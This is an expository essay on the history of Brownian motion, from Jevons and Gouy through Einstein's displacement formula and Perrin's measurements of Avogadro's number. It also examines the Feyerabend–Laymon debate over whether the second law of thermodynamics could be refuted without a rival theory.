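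In 1879 Jevons, who thought electricity caused Brownian motion, used soap to test the rival idea that surface tension caused it. Soap lowers the surface tension of water without making it a better conductor. The motion seemed to increase when he added soap, so Jevons rejected surface tension and considered his electrical theory confirmed. William Ord, who attributed the motion to chemical changes in the liquid, argued that the same experiment supported his own theory, because soap solutions undergo such changes.

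Jevons also compared old mixtures of clay and water with fresh ones over nine years. The motion in the old mixtures was at least as strong, and he called it "the best approach yet discovered to perpetual motion".

Jevons concluded that heat weakens the motion, which later work contradicted. He had found that charcoal powder settled almost completely within an hour in boiling water but remained suspended after eight hours in ice-cold water. However, he had measured how fast the powder sank, not how much it jiggled. Other observers thought that heat strengthens the motion. Giuseppe Botto, a physicist in Turin, had reported in 1840 that particles of glass and granite showed no motion like that of particles from plants. Maiocchi (1990), in *The case of Brownian motion*, criticises historians for describing a unanimity that never existed among nineteenth-century observers. Brown's and Wiener's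 experiments were good evidence against particular causes, but readers at the time had to weigh them against contrary reports.

### Molecular impacts and Nägeli's objection

After rejecting every outside cause he could think of, Wiener concluded that the motion must come from the liquid itself. His theory involved vibrating atoms of matter and ether, and few people accepted it. In 1867 Giovanni Cantoni, a physicist in Pavia, attributed the motion to collisions with the molecules of the liquid. Between 1877 and 1880 three Belgian Jesuits, Joseph Delsaulx, Ignace Carbonnelle and Julien Thirion, explained the motion with the kinetic theory.

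The leading kinetic theorists made no use of Brownian motion. *The concept of velocity in the history of Brownian motion* (Genthon, 2020) reports that James Clerk Maxwell and Rudolf Clausius published nothing on it, and that Ludwig Boltzmann mentioned it in an 1896 letter but never worked on it.

The molecular explanation also faced a serious objection, which Karl von Nägeli, a Swiss botanist who knew the kinetic theory well, published in 1879. As the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein describe it, he calculated the average speed of the molecules and then used the laws of elastic collision to find the speed that they could give a suspended particle. If a molecule of mass m and speed v strikes a resting particle of mass M head-on, the particle moves off at

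2mv / (m + M).

A grain a thousandth of a millimetre across and as dense as water is about 17 billion times as heavy as a water molecule. At room temperature the molecules move at roughly 640 metres a second. A single impact would therefore give the grain a speed of about 0.00007 millimetres a second, and the water's resistance would stop it before it had moved the width of an atom. But under a microscope, grains of this size visibly shift by around a thousandth of a millimetre in a second.

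Nägeli knew that many molecules strike a particle at once, but he expected the blows to cancel because they come from all sides. Writing about dust in the air, he concluded that a particle would behave "as if it were completely at rest". He thought forces of attraction or repulsion caused the visible motion.

Carbonnelle and Thirion explained why the molecular impacts on a particle do not cancel exactly. Suppose N equal impacts come at random from the left or the right. The surplus on one side will typically be about √N. For 10,000 impacts that is about 100, or 1 per cent of the total, and for a trillion impacts it is about a million, or 0.0001 per cent. The pressure on a large surface is therefore almost perfectly even, but on a very small one it varies from moment to moment in strength and direction, and this pushes the particle about.

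This explanation was essentially correct, but the Jesuits did not derive a measurable prediction from it. Perrin wrote in 1909 that their ideas had remained little known, partly because no adequate experiment supported them.

The Scottish chemist William Ramsay and the French physicist Louis-Georges Gouy answered Nägeli differently. They accepted that uncoordinated impacts were too weak to cause the motion, and supposed that large numbers of molecules in a liquid move together. Gouy thought this coordination had to extend over about a thousandth of a millimetre. The successful theories of 1905 and 1906 did not use this assumption.

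### Gouy's experiments

Gouy published his first results in 1888, in *Note sur le mouvement brownien*, and gave further details in 1889 and 1895. He began with particles of India ink and gamboge, a yellow resin, in drops of water under a glass cover sealed with paraffin to prevent evaporation. He then made each suspected cause in turn as weak or as strong as he could.

| Suspected cause | What Gouy did | Result |
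|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Set up the microscope in a basement, beside a basin of mercury whose surface would reveal any tremor | The grains moved as usual while the mercury was still, and no more than slightly faster when it was not |
| Currents from uneven heat | Put the specimen in a trough of water to even out its temperature | No change |
| Light | Varied its kind and its brightness | No change |
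| Magnetism and electricity | Applied an electromagnet and electric currents | No change |
| Life | Used poisons, acids and strong alkalis | The motion continued |
| Nature of the particles | Compared many substances | No difference between particles of the same size |

He also argued against currents on the grounds that a current carries neighbouring grains along together, while under the microscope each grain moved independently. He argued against outside causes in general by pointing to gas bubbles in liquid trapped inside quartz crystals, which were still moving after what he took to be thousands of years.

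Grains moved more when they were smaller and when the liquid was less viscous. Heat also increased the motion, though only a little at 60 or 70 °C.

Gouy concluded that the motion was caused by agitation inside the liquid, which the kinetic theory already described. According to Duplantier, he was the first to notice the conflict with the second law. With outside causes excluded, only the liquid's heat was left to supply the grains' energy. Gouy imagined attaching a mechanism to a grain to collect work from its motion. He inferred that Carnot's principle, as French physicists called the second law, might not hold for bodies about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

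Gouy admitted that an unknown cause might be at work, but saw no need to suppose one when the kinetic theory explained the main features of the motion. Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, and Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, disagree about whether Gouy could have reached his conclusion about the second law without that theory.

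Gouy's experiments greatly impressed some physicists. Perrin thought they had shown that no cause other than molecular agitation was imaginable. Langevin (1908), in *Sur la théorie du mouvement brownien*, was more measured, and credited Gouy with justifying the molecular hypothesis by experiment, at least qualitatively. But Sirtes and Oberheim report that, even after Gouy's work, the most widely accepted explanation was still that of the Austrian physiologist Siegmund Exner, in which heat or light sets up small currents.

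The conflict with the second law could also count against the view that molecular impacts move the particles. According to the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Wilhelm Röntgen, the discoverer of X-rays, wrote to Einstein in September 1906 to ask about the conflict, presenting it as an objection to this view that Gouy had already expressed.

### Exner's measurements

Until 1900 nearly all the evidence was qualitative. That year Felix Exner, Siegmund's son, published what Genthon describes as the first quantitative and repeated measurements of how the particles' speed depends on their size and on temperature. His results fit the kinetic theory poorly in two ways.

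One difficulty concerned the size of the speeds. Exner assumed that a suspended particle has the same average energy of motion as a molecule of the liquid, as the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein explain. If the particle has mass M and speed V, and the molecule has mass m and speed v, then

½mv² = ½MV², so v = V√(M/m).

Exner could therefore calculate the speed of the molecules from the measured speeds of the particles. Maiocchi cites a speed of about 0.0032 millimetres a second for particles roughly a thousandth of a millimetre across. With the masses used above, this gives the water molecules a speed of about 0.4 metres a second, over a thousand times too slow. Exner's own results also disagreed with the accepted estimates.

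The other difficulty was the effect of temperature. According to the kinetic theory, the average of V² is proportional to absolute temperature, so it should fall to zero at −273 °C. Exner's measurements lay on a straight line that reached zero at −20 °C. Between 20 and 70 °C, the kinetic theory predicts a 17 per cent rise in V², but on Exner's line V² more than doubles.

A grain changes direction too often for anyone to follow its true path under a microscope, so Exner had not measured the speed that appears in the equation. Perrin later pointed out that warming a liquid also makes it less viscous, so all the early experiments on temperature had mainly measured the effect of viscosity. Neither problem was clear in 1900, when the best numbers available seemed to show that the kinetic theory could not explain Brownian motion.

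Accounts differ on what Exner himself thought of his results. Sirtes and Oberheim say he was among those who tried to show that the kinetic theory gave no satisfactory explanation of Brownian motion. Genthon, relying on Maiocchi's research, reports that Exner had no opinion on the result and did not regard it as an argument for or against any theory.

### Poincaré in St Louis

Gouy's work reached a wider audience through the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré. On 24 September 1904 (Giacomini 2026, *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904*), Poincaré addressed the International Congress of Arts and Science in St Louis on the general principles of physics and the recent discoveries that seemed to threaten them. An English version appeared as *The Present and the Future of Mathematical Physics* (1906).

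Poincaré told his audience that physicists had long ignored Brownian motion because they assumed the microscope's light heated the water and caused currents. Gouy had looked more closely and "saw, or believed he saw", that this explanation was untenable. If Gouy was right, heat was constantly turning back into motion, which Poincaré called the opposite of Carnot's principle.

Maxwell had imagined a tiny being who could violate the second law by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Poincaré said that people no longer needed the eye of Maxwell's demon to watch the world run backwards, because a microscope was enough. He also answered Nägeli with the statistical argument that a body a tenth of a millimetre across receives so many molecular impacts that they balance, while the smallest particles receive too few to balance exactly. He concluded that one of the principles of physics was already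 in danger.

Poincaré did not say that the second law had failed. At the end of the lecture, in a passage that Sirtes and Oberheim quote, he said that nothing yet proved that the principles would not come through the fight victorious and intact. Sirtes and Oberheim take him to mean the principles of thermodynamics. But the lecture also dealt with others, including the principle of relativity, so he was probably referring to all of them, not just the second law.

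## How Einstein's theory made Brownian motion measurable evidence

Less than eight months after Poincaré's lecture, *Annalen der Physik* received Albert Einstein's paper *On the Movement of Small Particles Suspended in Stationary Liquids*. Einstein (1905) argued that if heat is molecular motion, particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across must wander visibly when suspended in a liquid, and he calculated how far they should wander.

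Einstein predicted the movement of suspended particles without setting out to explain Brown's observations. In a recollection that Sirtes and Oberheim quote, he said he had been looking for facts that would guarantee the existence of atoms of a definite size, and found that the kinetic theory required this movement. In the paper he wrote only that it might be the same as Brownian motion, because his information about Brownian motion was too imprecise for him to judge.

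Einstein said in advance that if experimenters found the movement and it followed his laws, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true even for bodies large enough to see under a microscope. If the prediction failed, he said, that would be "a weighty argument" against the kinetic theory. Microscopists had been watching grains move since 1827, but it was still an open question whether the grains moved as much as he predicted.

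### From osmotic pressure to displacement

Nägeli had tried to work out what a molecular impact does to a grain. Einstein avoided that problem by considering how a large number of grains spread through a liquid.

He began with osmotic pressure. When a membrane lets water through but holds back sugar, the dissolved sugar pushes on the membrane. The Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff had found that in dilute solutions this pressure p follows the same law as the pressure of a gas:

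p = nRθ/N.

Here n is the number of dissolved molecules per cubic metre, R is the gas constant (8.31 joules per mole per degree), θ is the absolute temperature, and N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole.

According to the kinetic theory, osmotic pressure depends on the number of particles, not their size. A grain of resin therefore counts as a very large molecule, and Einstein applied the same equation to it. Phenomenological thermodynamics gave no reason to do this, because it treated a visible grain as a lump of matter that sinks or floats and exerts no osmotic pressure. So the derivation departs from T at its first step.

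Now suppose that a steady force F, such as the grain's weight in water, pulls on every grain. The grains crowd together in the direction of the force until the difference in osmotic pressure across each thin layer supports the grains inside it. If n changes by dn over a distance dx, this balance requires

nF = (Rθ/N) × dn/dx.

The same steady state also involves two opposing flows of grains. A sphere of radius a, moving through a liquid of viscosity η, meets a resistance of 6πηa times its speed. This is Stokes's law. The force therefore moves each grain at a speed F/(6πηa), and nF/(6πηa) grains cross each square metre every second. Random motion carries grains the other way, from the crowded region to the sparser one, at a rate D × dn/dx. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the grains spread. In the steady state the flows cancel:

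D × dn/dx = nF/(6πηa).

Replacing nF with its value from the previous equation gives

D = Rθ/(6πηaN).

The force has dropped out, so the result also applies to grains that nothing is pulling.

D describes many grains together, but an experimenter needs to know how far one grain will move. Perrin's *Atoms* (1916) gives a simplified argument that goes back to Einstein. Suppose that in a time t every grain moves a distance λ, half to the left and half to the right, and that a plane across the liquid has an average of n₁ grains per cubic metre in the layer of width λ on its left and n₂ in the layer on its right. Half the grains in each layer cross the plane, so the net number moving right, per square metre, is ½λ(n₁ − n₂). The centres of the layers are λ apart, so diffusion should carry Dt(n₁ − n₂)/λ grains across each square metre. The two numbers must be equal, so λ² = 2Dt.

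Real grains move different distances. Einstein's fuller proof allows for this and yields the same result for the average of the squared displacement, ⟨x²⟩, along any one axis:

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt = Rθt/(3πηaN).

A grain's typical displacement grows with the square root of the elapsed time. The grain takes four times as long to get twice as far, because its later movements often undo earlier ones.

Marian Smoluchowski, a physicist in Lemberg (now Lviv), published his own theory in 1906, based more directly on molecular collisions. Pohl notes in *The theory of Brownian motion* that Smoluchowski's value for the mean square displacement was 64/27 times Einstein's. According to the editors of Einstein's Collected Papers, Langevin argued in 1908 that Smoluchowski's method gives Einstein's result when correctly applied.

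For a sphere 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across in water at 20 °C, a is 5 × 10⁻⁷ metres, η is 1.0 × 10⁻³ pascal-seconds and θ is 293 degrees. With the modern value of N, 6.02 × 10²³, the diffusion coefficient is

D = (8.31 × 293)/(6π × 1.0 × 10⁻³ × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 6.02 × 10²³) ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻¹³ m²/s.

The typical displacement, √(2Dt), is then about 0.9 micrometres in a second and 7 in a minute. Einstein's figures were 0.8 and 6, lower mainly because he used the viscosity of water at 9.5 °C, according to the notes to his Collected Papers.

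Such distances are easy to see under a good microscope. An experimenter can also measure every quantity in the formula except N, so each set of displacements yields a value for N. If those values had varied with the size of the grains or the choice of liquid, or had disagreed badly with physicists' existing estimates from gases, they would have cast serious doubt on the kinetic explanation.

### Why speed was the wrong quantity

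Before 1905, experimenters who wanted numbers had tried to measure how fast the grains move. The kinetic theory predicts this speed by the rule Exner used, that a grain and a molecule have equal average energies. If the one-micrometre sphere is as dense as water, its mass is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, and it should move at about 3 millimetres a second along any one axis. That is nearly 3,000 times its own width every second, and no microscopist had seen a grain move that fast.

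The discrepancy arises because friction takes away most of a grain's speed in a time of about m/(6πηa), where m is the grain's mass. For this sphere, that is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ seconds. The grain keeps moving because fresh impacts restore the energy that friction removes. *Theoretical Remarks on Brownian Motion* (Einstein, 1907) described this supply of impulses as the reverse of internal friction. The impulses are almost unrelated to the grain's previous direction, so after about 10⁻⁷ seconds it is moving about as fast as before but in an unrelated direction.

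An observer who records a grain's position twice can measure only the straight line between the two points. Dividing its length by the time between the measurements gives an apparent speed, which depends on the length of that interval.

| Time between sightings | Typical displacement along one axis (micrometres) | Apparent speed (micrometres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7.2 | 0.12 |
| 1 second | 0.93 | 0.93 |
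| 1/20 second | 0.21 | 4.1 |
| 1/1,000 second | 0.029 | 29 |

A grain's actual speed is about 2,800 micrometres a second, roughly 3,000 times the apparent speed measured from sightings one second apart. More frequent sightings give a higher apparent speed, which begins to level off only when they are about a ten-millionth of a second apart. Einstein's formula fails for shorter intervals because it would make the speed infinite as the interval approached zero, as he explained in his 1906 review of Brownian motion. Exner's figure of 3.2 micrometres a second had seemed to count against the kinetic theory, but it is about what the formula gives for an observer who notes a grain's position six times a second.

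According to the editorial commentary in the Collected Papers, inconsistent results such as Exner's had hinted at the problem, but nobody discussed it explicitly before Einstein and Smoluchowski. Both replaced speed with displacement over a chosen time. The kinetic theory therefore not only explained existing observations but also gave experimenters a reason to measure displacement instead of speed, which they could have done decades earlier with the same microscopes.

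### Svedberg, Seddig and Henri

The first tests went badly. The Swedish chemist The Svedberg ("The" is short for Theodor) studied platinum particles about 50 millionths of a millimetre across. He used an ultramicroscope, which lights particles from the side so that those too small to resolve appear as bright points. He made the liquid flow so that each jiggling particle traced a wavy streak, then measured the height of the waves.

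A random path has no regular waves. According to the editors of the Collected Papers, Svedberg warned readers not to conclude that the motion was an oscillation. He still analysed it as one, and compared the size of the waves with Einstein's root-mean-square displacement. Later accounts differ on how far his numbers were from the prediction. The editors say they disagreed "slightly", Langevin put the gap at a factor of about four, and Perrin thought the lengths were six or seven times too great. The differences are not surprising, since the height of a wave is not the same quantity as the displacement of a randomly moving particle.

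Svedberg had also compared apparent speeds with the kinetic prediction. He reported about 0.03 centimetres a second for his platinum particles, but Einstein calculated that their actual speed should be 8.6 centimetres a second, nearly 300 times higher. Einstein wrote his 1907 paper mainly to explain why nobody could observe this speed. He gave 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ seconds as the time friction would take to remove nine tenths of a particle's speed, though his figures give about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, a shorter time that strengthens his point. Two years later, he told Perrin in a letter that he had corrected only the worst of Svedberg's errors because he could not bring himself to spoil Svedberg's pleasure in the work.

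Max Seddig tested how the motion depends on temperature. He photographed cinnabar grains a tenth of a second apart at 17 °C and at 90 °C and compared the displacements, so he did not need to know the size of the grains. Einstein's formula predicts that the grains move about 2.05 times as far at the higher temperature, and Seddig found 2.2. Perrin considered the difference well within the possible error. As in the earlier experiments on temperature, though, most of the effect came from the change in viscosity. The rise in absolute temperature alone would have increased the displacement by only about 12 per cent.

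The most serious contrary result came from Victor Henri in Paris, who filmed grains at twenty frames a second and published his measurements in 1908. Perrin called them "distinctly unfavourable" to Einstein's theory. The Science Bookstore's *Etudes cinematographique du mouvement brownien* (2017), a bookseller's page that quotes an unnamed history, reports that Henri's displacements were three times those predicted. Avogadro's number is inversely proportional to the square of the displacement, so the value calculated from his measurements would be nine times too small.

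The editors report that Einstein thought poor temperature control was the main difficulty with both Seddig's and Henri's photographs. But warming alone could not account for a factor of three, since even in water at its boiling point a grain should move only about twice as far as at 20 °C. Currents in unevenly heated water might have carried the grains further, but Perrin considered Henri's method correct and said he did not know what had gone wrong.

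Perrin remembered how readily people had concluded from Henri's film that the theory must contain some unsupported hypothesis, and he took this as a sign of how little faith they had in theories. In 1908 the kinetic explanation had an anomaly of its own, from an experiment better designed than most of those supporting it. The anomaly lost its importance because other measurements repeatedly agreed with the theory, even though no one had identified the error in Henri's.

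### Perrin's columns of grains

Jean Perrin, a physical chemist in Paris, started with an experiment that required no measurement of motion. If grains behave like large molecules, a column of them should thin out with height as the atmosphere does. The balance between weight and osmotic pressure in Einstein's derivation leads to the formula

n = n₀ × e^(−Nwh/Rθ),

where n₀ is the concentration at the bottom, n the concentration at height h, and w the weight of a grain less the weight of the water it displaces. Stokes's law does not appear, except as one way of finding the size of the grains. The experiment therefore tests the step at which Einstein departed from phenomenological thermodynamics, separately from the rest of his derivation. Perrin reached the formula on his own, apparently without knowing that Einstein had derived a similar one.

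Perrin needed spheres of nearly equal size. He made spherical grains of many sizes by adding water to an alcoholic solution of gamboge, then separated the larger from the smaller by spinning them repeatedly in a centrifuge. To find their radius, he measured rows of grains lying side by side, counted the grains that a known quantity of resin had produced, and applied Stokes's law to the speed at which a cloud of grains sank. The chemist Jacques Duclaux had doubted whether that law applied to such small objects in constant agitation. The three methods agreed to within about 1 per cent for the most carefully prepared emulsions, which was evidence that it did.

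Perrin put a drop of emulsion in a glass cell a tenth of a millimetre deep. His microscope brought only a slice about a micrometre thick into focus, so he could count the grains at one height and then move to another. Hundreds of grains drifting in and out of view were impossible to count, so he blocked most of the field with a foil disc with a pinhole in it. He then saw at most five or six grains at a time, and noted the number at regular intervals, for example every fifteen seconds.

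In one series of 13,000 grains, the concentrations at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 micrometres were in the proportions

100, 47, 22.6 and 12.

The concentration of grains should fall by the same fraction with each equal step up in height, and the sequence of this kind closest to Perrin's measurements was 100, 48, 23 and 11.1. Perrin found the same distribution after three hours as after fifteen days, so the grains were not just sinking slowly.

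These numbers are enough for a rough calculation of N. The grains had a radius of 0.212 micrometres and were denser than water by 0.207 grams per cubic centimetre, so w was about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons. The concentration fell from 100 to 12 over 90 micrometres. At 20 °C,

N = Rθ × ln(100/12)/(wh) ≈ (2,435 × 2.12)/(7.3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³.

Perrin's own value for Avogadro's number from this series was 7.05 × 10²³. A more accurate series, with 17,000 larger and more uniform grains, gave 6.82 × 10²³. Calculations from the viscosity of gases had given about 6.2 × 10²³, with an uncertainty of perhaps 30 per cent.

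He and his colleagues also tried mastic, another plant resin, in place of gamboge, and grains whose volumes differed by a factor of fifty. They varied the water's temperature from −9 °C to 60 °C. They also replaced the water with glycerine containing a little water, which was 125 times as viscous as water and dense enough that the grains gathered at the top. N stayed between 6.5 and 7.2 × 10²³.

Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et grandeurs moléculaires*, found the agreement striking because nobody could have ruled out before the experiment that the grains would remain evenly spread over so small a height, which would have made N zero, or that they would all settle on the bottom, which would have made it infinite. Every result fell close to the expected value. His best figure for N is 13 per cent above the modern one, so he had probably not removed every systematic error, despite his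 claim that the method allowed unlimited precision. But that error is small compared with the range of results that had seemed possible.

### Displacements and rotations

The displacement formula still had to be tested on grains of known size. In 1908 Perrin's doctoral student Chaudesaigues used the gamboge grains whose vertical distribution had given a good value for N. He marked the positions of single grains every thirty seconds with a camera lucida, an optical attachment that lets an observer see the microscope's image and a sheet of paper together. According to the editors of the Collected Papers, his results, unlike Henri's, were in "excellent agreement" with Einstein's formula.

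Perrin also checked the assumption that the movement is completely irregular. At Langevin's suggestion, he took 500 thirty-second displacements of grains about 0.73 micrometres across and redrew them as though all the grains had started from the same point. The end points scattered around that point, and the number in each ring around it was close to the number calculated from the laws of chance. The root-mean-square distance from the centre was 7.84 micrometres. With the modern value of N, the formula gives 7.8 for water at 15 °C and 8.4 at 20 °C, so measuring N accurately required monitoring the temperature closely.

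Further series of measurements covered grains whose masses differed by a factor of more than 15,000, in liquids whose viscosities differed by a factor of 125. In the most viscous liquid, a grain moved only about 2 micrometres in five minutes. From the displacements, Perrin calculated that N was about 6.9 × 10²³, close to the value he got from the vertical distribution.

Einstein had also predicted that grains should rotate randomly as they move. The mean square angle of rotation depends on the grain's volume, so in one second a sphere 1 micrometre across should typically turn about 90 degrees, and a sphere 10 micrometres across should turn only about 3 degrees. Perrin measured the rotation of large mastic spheres and obtained about 6.5 × 10²³ for N. Einstein told him in 1909 that he would not have thought the measurement feasible, and had regarded the formula as "only a pretty trifle".

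The agreement was evidence against all the suspected outside causes at once, whereas Gouy had ruled them out one at a time. Einstein's formula contains the temperature and viscosity of the liquid and the size of the grain, but no term for light, electric charge or chemical composition. If small currents or electrical forces had been moving the grains, there would have been no reason to expect their displacements to give the same N as their vertical distribution, or either value to be close to the one from gases. An unknown cause would have had to produce the same effects as molecular impacts on grains of different materials and sizes, in liquids of very different viscosity.

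### Ostwald's change of mind and Smoluchowski's verdict

The best-known convert was Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who had argued for years that science should describe transformations of energy and do without atoms. In the preface to the 1909 edition of his chemistry textbook, he wrote that he was now convinced that matter is made of discrete particles. His reasons were that physicists such as J. J. Thomson had isolated and counted electrically charged particles in gases, and that researchers, above all Perrin, had shown that Brownian motion agrees with the kinetic theory.

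Ostwald's conversion is therefore evidence that the Brownian experiments mattered, but not that they would have convinced him without the work on gases. Sirtes and Oberheim add that even the most orthodox supporters of classical thermodynamics, including Ostwald, came to accept that it had only limited validity. But the preface was about atoms, and a chemist could accept atoms in 1909 without having thought much about what they implied for the second law.

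Smoluchowski addressed that question in 1912, when he drew the evidence together. He wrote that the second law, in the usual version from Clausius and Thomson, "is surely not right". Bodies can set themselves in motion using their own heat and do work against gravity, and differences in density can arise spontaneously. Perrin's emulsions contained simple examples. Each grain weighed more than the water it displaced, yet grains kept rising from the crowded lower layers to the sparser upper ones, with energy from the heat of the water.

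The case against the exact law rested on displacements and counts of grains, not on measurements of that heat. Experimenters could connect these observations with heat only through a theory about molecules. Smoluchowski thought that confirming the energy fluctuations with a calorimeter, an instrument that measures heat, was "totally hopeless". According to the kinetic theory, the temperature of a cubic centimetre of water at room temperature typically fluctuates by about half a billionth of a degree.

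Smoluchowski kept a weaker form of the second law. He argued that no automatic device could use the fluctuations to produce work indefinitely, because any valve or catch small enough to respond to them would itself fluctuate. The Dutch physicist Leonard Ornstein suggested restricting classical thermodynamics to systems so large that fluctuations rarely matter, and modern textbooks often include such a restriction. By the time Ornstein suggested this, physicists who had followed the experiments widely accepted that the exact law was flawed, though Laymon denies that they had needed a rival theory to find the flaw.

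## Whether the historical record supports Feyerabend

The dispute between Feyerabend and Laymon concerns the twenty years between Gouy's first paper on Brownian motion, in 1888, and Perrin's measurements. If Gouy had already shown that the heat of the water drives the grains, physicists could have shown that the second law does not hold exactly before anyone used the kinetic theory to predict how far a grain should move. Otherwise, the kinetic theory supplied something his experiments lacked.

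Feyerabend used the example often but did little historical work on it, so his critics and defenders had to work out the history themselves. Gillies (2023), in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, reports that John Preston counted eleven places where the example appears and found no detailed account of the history in any of them. Sirtes and Oberheim trace the example to a book that David Bohm published in 1957.

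### The measurements Feyerabend asked for

Feyerabend held that a direct refutation would have needed the grain's exact path and the heat drawn from the water, and he was right that nobody at the time could have measured either. A sphere of radius a moving at speed v through water of viscosity η does work against the resistance at a rate of 6πηav². For a sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, observed once a second, the apparent speed along one axis gives about 8 × 10⁻²¹ watts. The speed the kinetic theory predicts gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, roughly nine million times as much, so an experimenter who calculated the work from the visible motion would have missed nearly all of it. A thermometer would not have detected the heat drawn from the water, because friction returns the energy almost as soon as the grain takes it, and on average the water does not cool.

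But refuting the second law may not require tracking the grain or measuring the heat. The exact law forbids any continuing conversion of heat into motion, however slow, in water at a uniform temperature. A critic therefore has to establish where the energy comes from, but not how much there is, and could do so by excluding every source except the heat of the water.

### Laymon's reply

Laymon argued that the scientific difficulty was justifying a correct and relevant description of the motion. Anyone with a good microscope could see that the grains moved, which was compatible with T. T conflicts with the fuller description that the grains keep moving at a constant temperature with no energy from outside. Nobody could establish that description just by watching the grains, so it needed support from further experiments.

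Laymon thought Gouy's experiments provided this support. Gouy had removed or varied each outside cause he suspected, and the motion had continued. To interpret these tests he needed background knowledge, such as the fact that a basin of mercury reveals tremors and that a water trough evens out temperature. None of this knowledge came from a rival to T. Laymon concluded that no alternative theory was needed to justify a description that refutes T, and that historically nobody had thought one was.

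Gouy made a similar claim about part of his work. Coko (2024), in *Controlling the Unobservable*, quotes Gouy's 1889 statement that certain results held as experimental facts "apart from any theoretical idea". One was that Brownian motion occurs at constant temperature without any external cause.

Laymon conceded to Feyerabend that the refuting fact was hidden in a real sense, because observers could not simply see which description was correct. He also accepted that a successful rival gives inductive support to that description, by making it more probable. In his account, this support depends crucially on arguments that show how the fit with experiment could be improved.

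Max Seddig's work on the effect of temperature on Brownian motion may illustrate how a theory can guide an experiment. According to Maiocchi, when Seddig's data disagreed with Einstein's formula, he looked for flaws in his experimental procedure, so the formula helped him find where the experiment might need improvement. This is useful if the flaws are real and he can correct them, but it is risky because an experimenter who looks for errors only when the results disagree with a theory will tend to end up agreeing with it.

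Given Laymon's concessions, part of the disagreement is about degree. Suppose elimination lowers the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.4, and a rival's successful predictions lower it further to 0.02. Someone who thinks 0.4 is low enough to count as a refutation will agree with Laymon, and someone who requires a much lower probability will agree with Feyerabend. But Feyerabend also made the stronger claim that refutation was impossible without the rival, and no choice of threshold can support that.

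### What earlier researchers noticed

Coko uses nineteenth-century experiments to dispute Feyerabend's account. He argues that Jevons's nine-year comparison of old and new clay suspensions shows that people could see that Brownian motion was relevant to the second law without considering the kinetic theory. He also thinks these experiments make it less certain that experiment alone could not have challenged the law.

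Jevons is a weak example. He compared Brownian motion to perpetual motion, but he thought electricity caused it. Motion driven by an electrical source does not violate the second law, so his remark is not evidence that he saw a conflict.

Christian Wiener's work is a better test of Feyerabend's argument. By 1863 he had excluded every outside cause of Brownian motion he could think of and concluded that the motion came from the liquid itself, as Gouy did 25 years later. The second law of thermodynamics was already more than a decade old. Wiener used his result to support his own theory of atoms, but it was Gouy who later noticed the conflict with the law.

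Accepting the kinetic theory was not enough either. The Belgian Jesuits used it to explain Brownian motion a decade before Gouy but do not seem to have noticed the conflict. Gouy used the theory and also carefully ruled out other causes. These are only a few cases, and the researchers differed in many other ways, including how much thermodynamics they knew. The cases fit the modest claim that a rival theory helps people see what an observation is relevant to, but they do not show that nobody could have seen it without one.

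### The unknown energy source

Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, defended Feyerabend against Laymon. He argued that the second law had not been refuted before experimenters confirmed the predictions of the kinetic theory, and that it could not have been refuted unless they had confirmed remarkable predictions of some rival. Gouy could test and eliminate only the causes he had thought of, and Couvalis objected that the motion might have turned out to be "due to the action of an unknown energy source" (quoted in Sirtes and Oberheim).

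Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy reached his conclusion before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895. Physicists of the 1880s did not know every way energy can reach a specimen. X-rays are not a very plausible cause of Brownian motion, though, because Röntgen needed a high-voltage tube to produce them, and Brown had seen the motion in 1827 without one.

Radioactivity is a better example. Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896, and within a few years physicists knew that radium continuously gives off about a tenth of a watt of heat per gram without any visible fuel. A trillionth of a gram of radium therefore releases more than ten million times the 8 × 10⁻²¹ watts that a grain's visible motion seems to require. So an undiscovered source could have been extremely weak and still had enough energy, though it would also have had to push the grains about and not just warm the water.

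Gouy's evidence already limited what such a source could be like. It had to act for years, affect particles of the same size equally whatever they were made of, and move neighbouring particles independently of each other. It also had to be unaffected by any of the changes Gouy had tried. A defender of T could still suppose that such a source existed, but had no independent evidence for it.

Couvalis's later work, *Riffing on Feyerabend* (2023), suggests a reason to discount the objection. Couvalis reports with approval the philosopher Dudley Shapere's view that scientists rightly ignore doubt in general and take seriously only specific doubts grounded in evidence. The bare possibility of an unknown energy source looks much like doubt in general. If scientists had to rule out every such possibility before accepting a result, they could never attribute an effect to a cause.

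Jevons's results with dissolved salts and acids, however, raised more specific doubts about Gouy's work, because they suggested that chemistry or electricity played some part in the motion. Maiocchi faults the historian Mary Jo Nye for writing that Gouy had "definitively established" the main characteristics of Brownian motion, when observers still disagreed about them. He notes that in 1908 Victor Henri found that a little hydrochloric acid slowed the grains by a factor of about nine. These results give better grounds than X-rays for doubting that elimination had settled the matter by 1895.

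### Could an unknown source explain Perrin's results?

Perrin's results are also logically compatible with a source of energy that no one has thought of. He never measured the heat leaving the water, and, like Gouy, he could not list every possible cause. If the mere possibility of an unknown source prevents a refutation, then neither Perrin nor anyone else has refuted T.

The two cases differ, as Couvalis needs them to. Gouy showed that the motion continued when he changed the conditions, whereas Perrin's separate measurements agreed on the value of Avogadro's number, N.

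A rough calculation shows how unlikely this agreement would be if an unknown source were moving the grains. Suppose their displacements could then have given an apparent N anywhere in a range of four powers of ten, with each power of ten equally likely. The chance of a value within 10 per cent of the one from the vertical distribution would be log₁₀(1.1/0.9)/4, or about 2 per cent. The range is invented, and a defender of T could dispute it. But the same source would also have to account for Perrin's other results.

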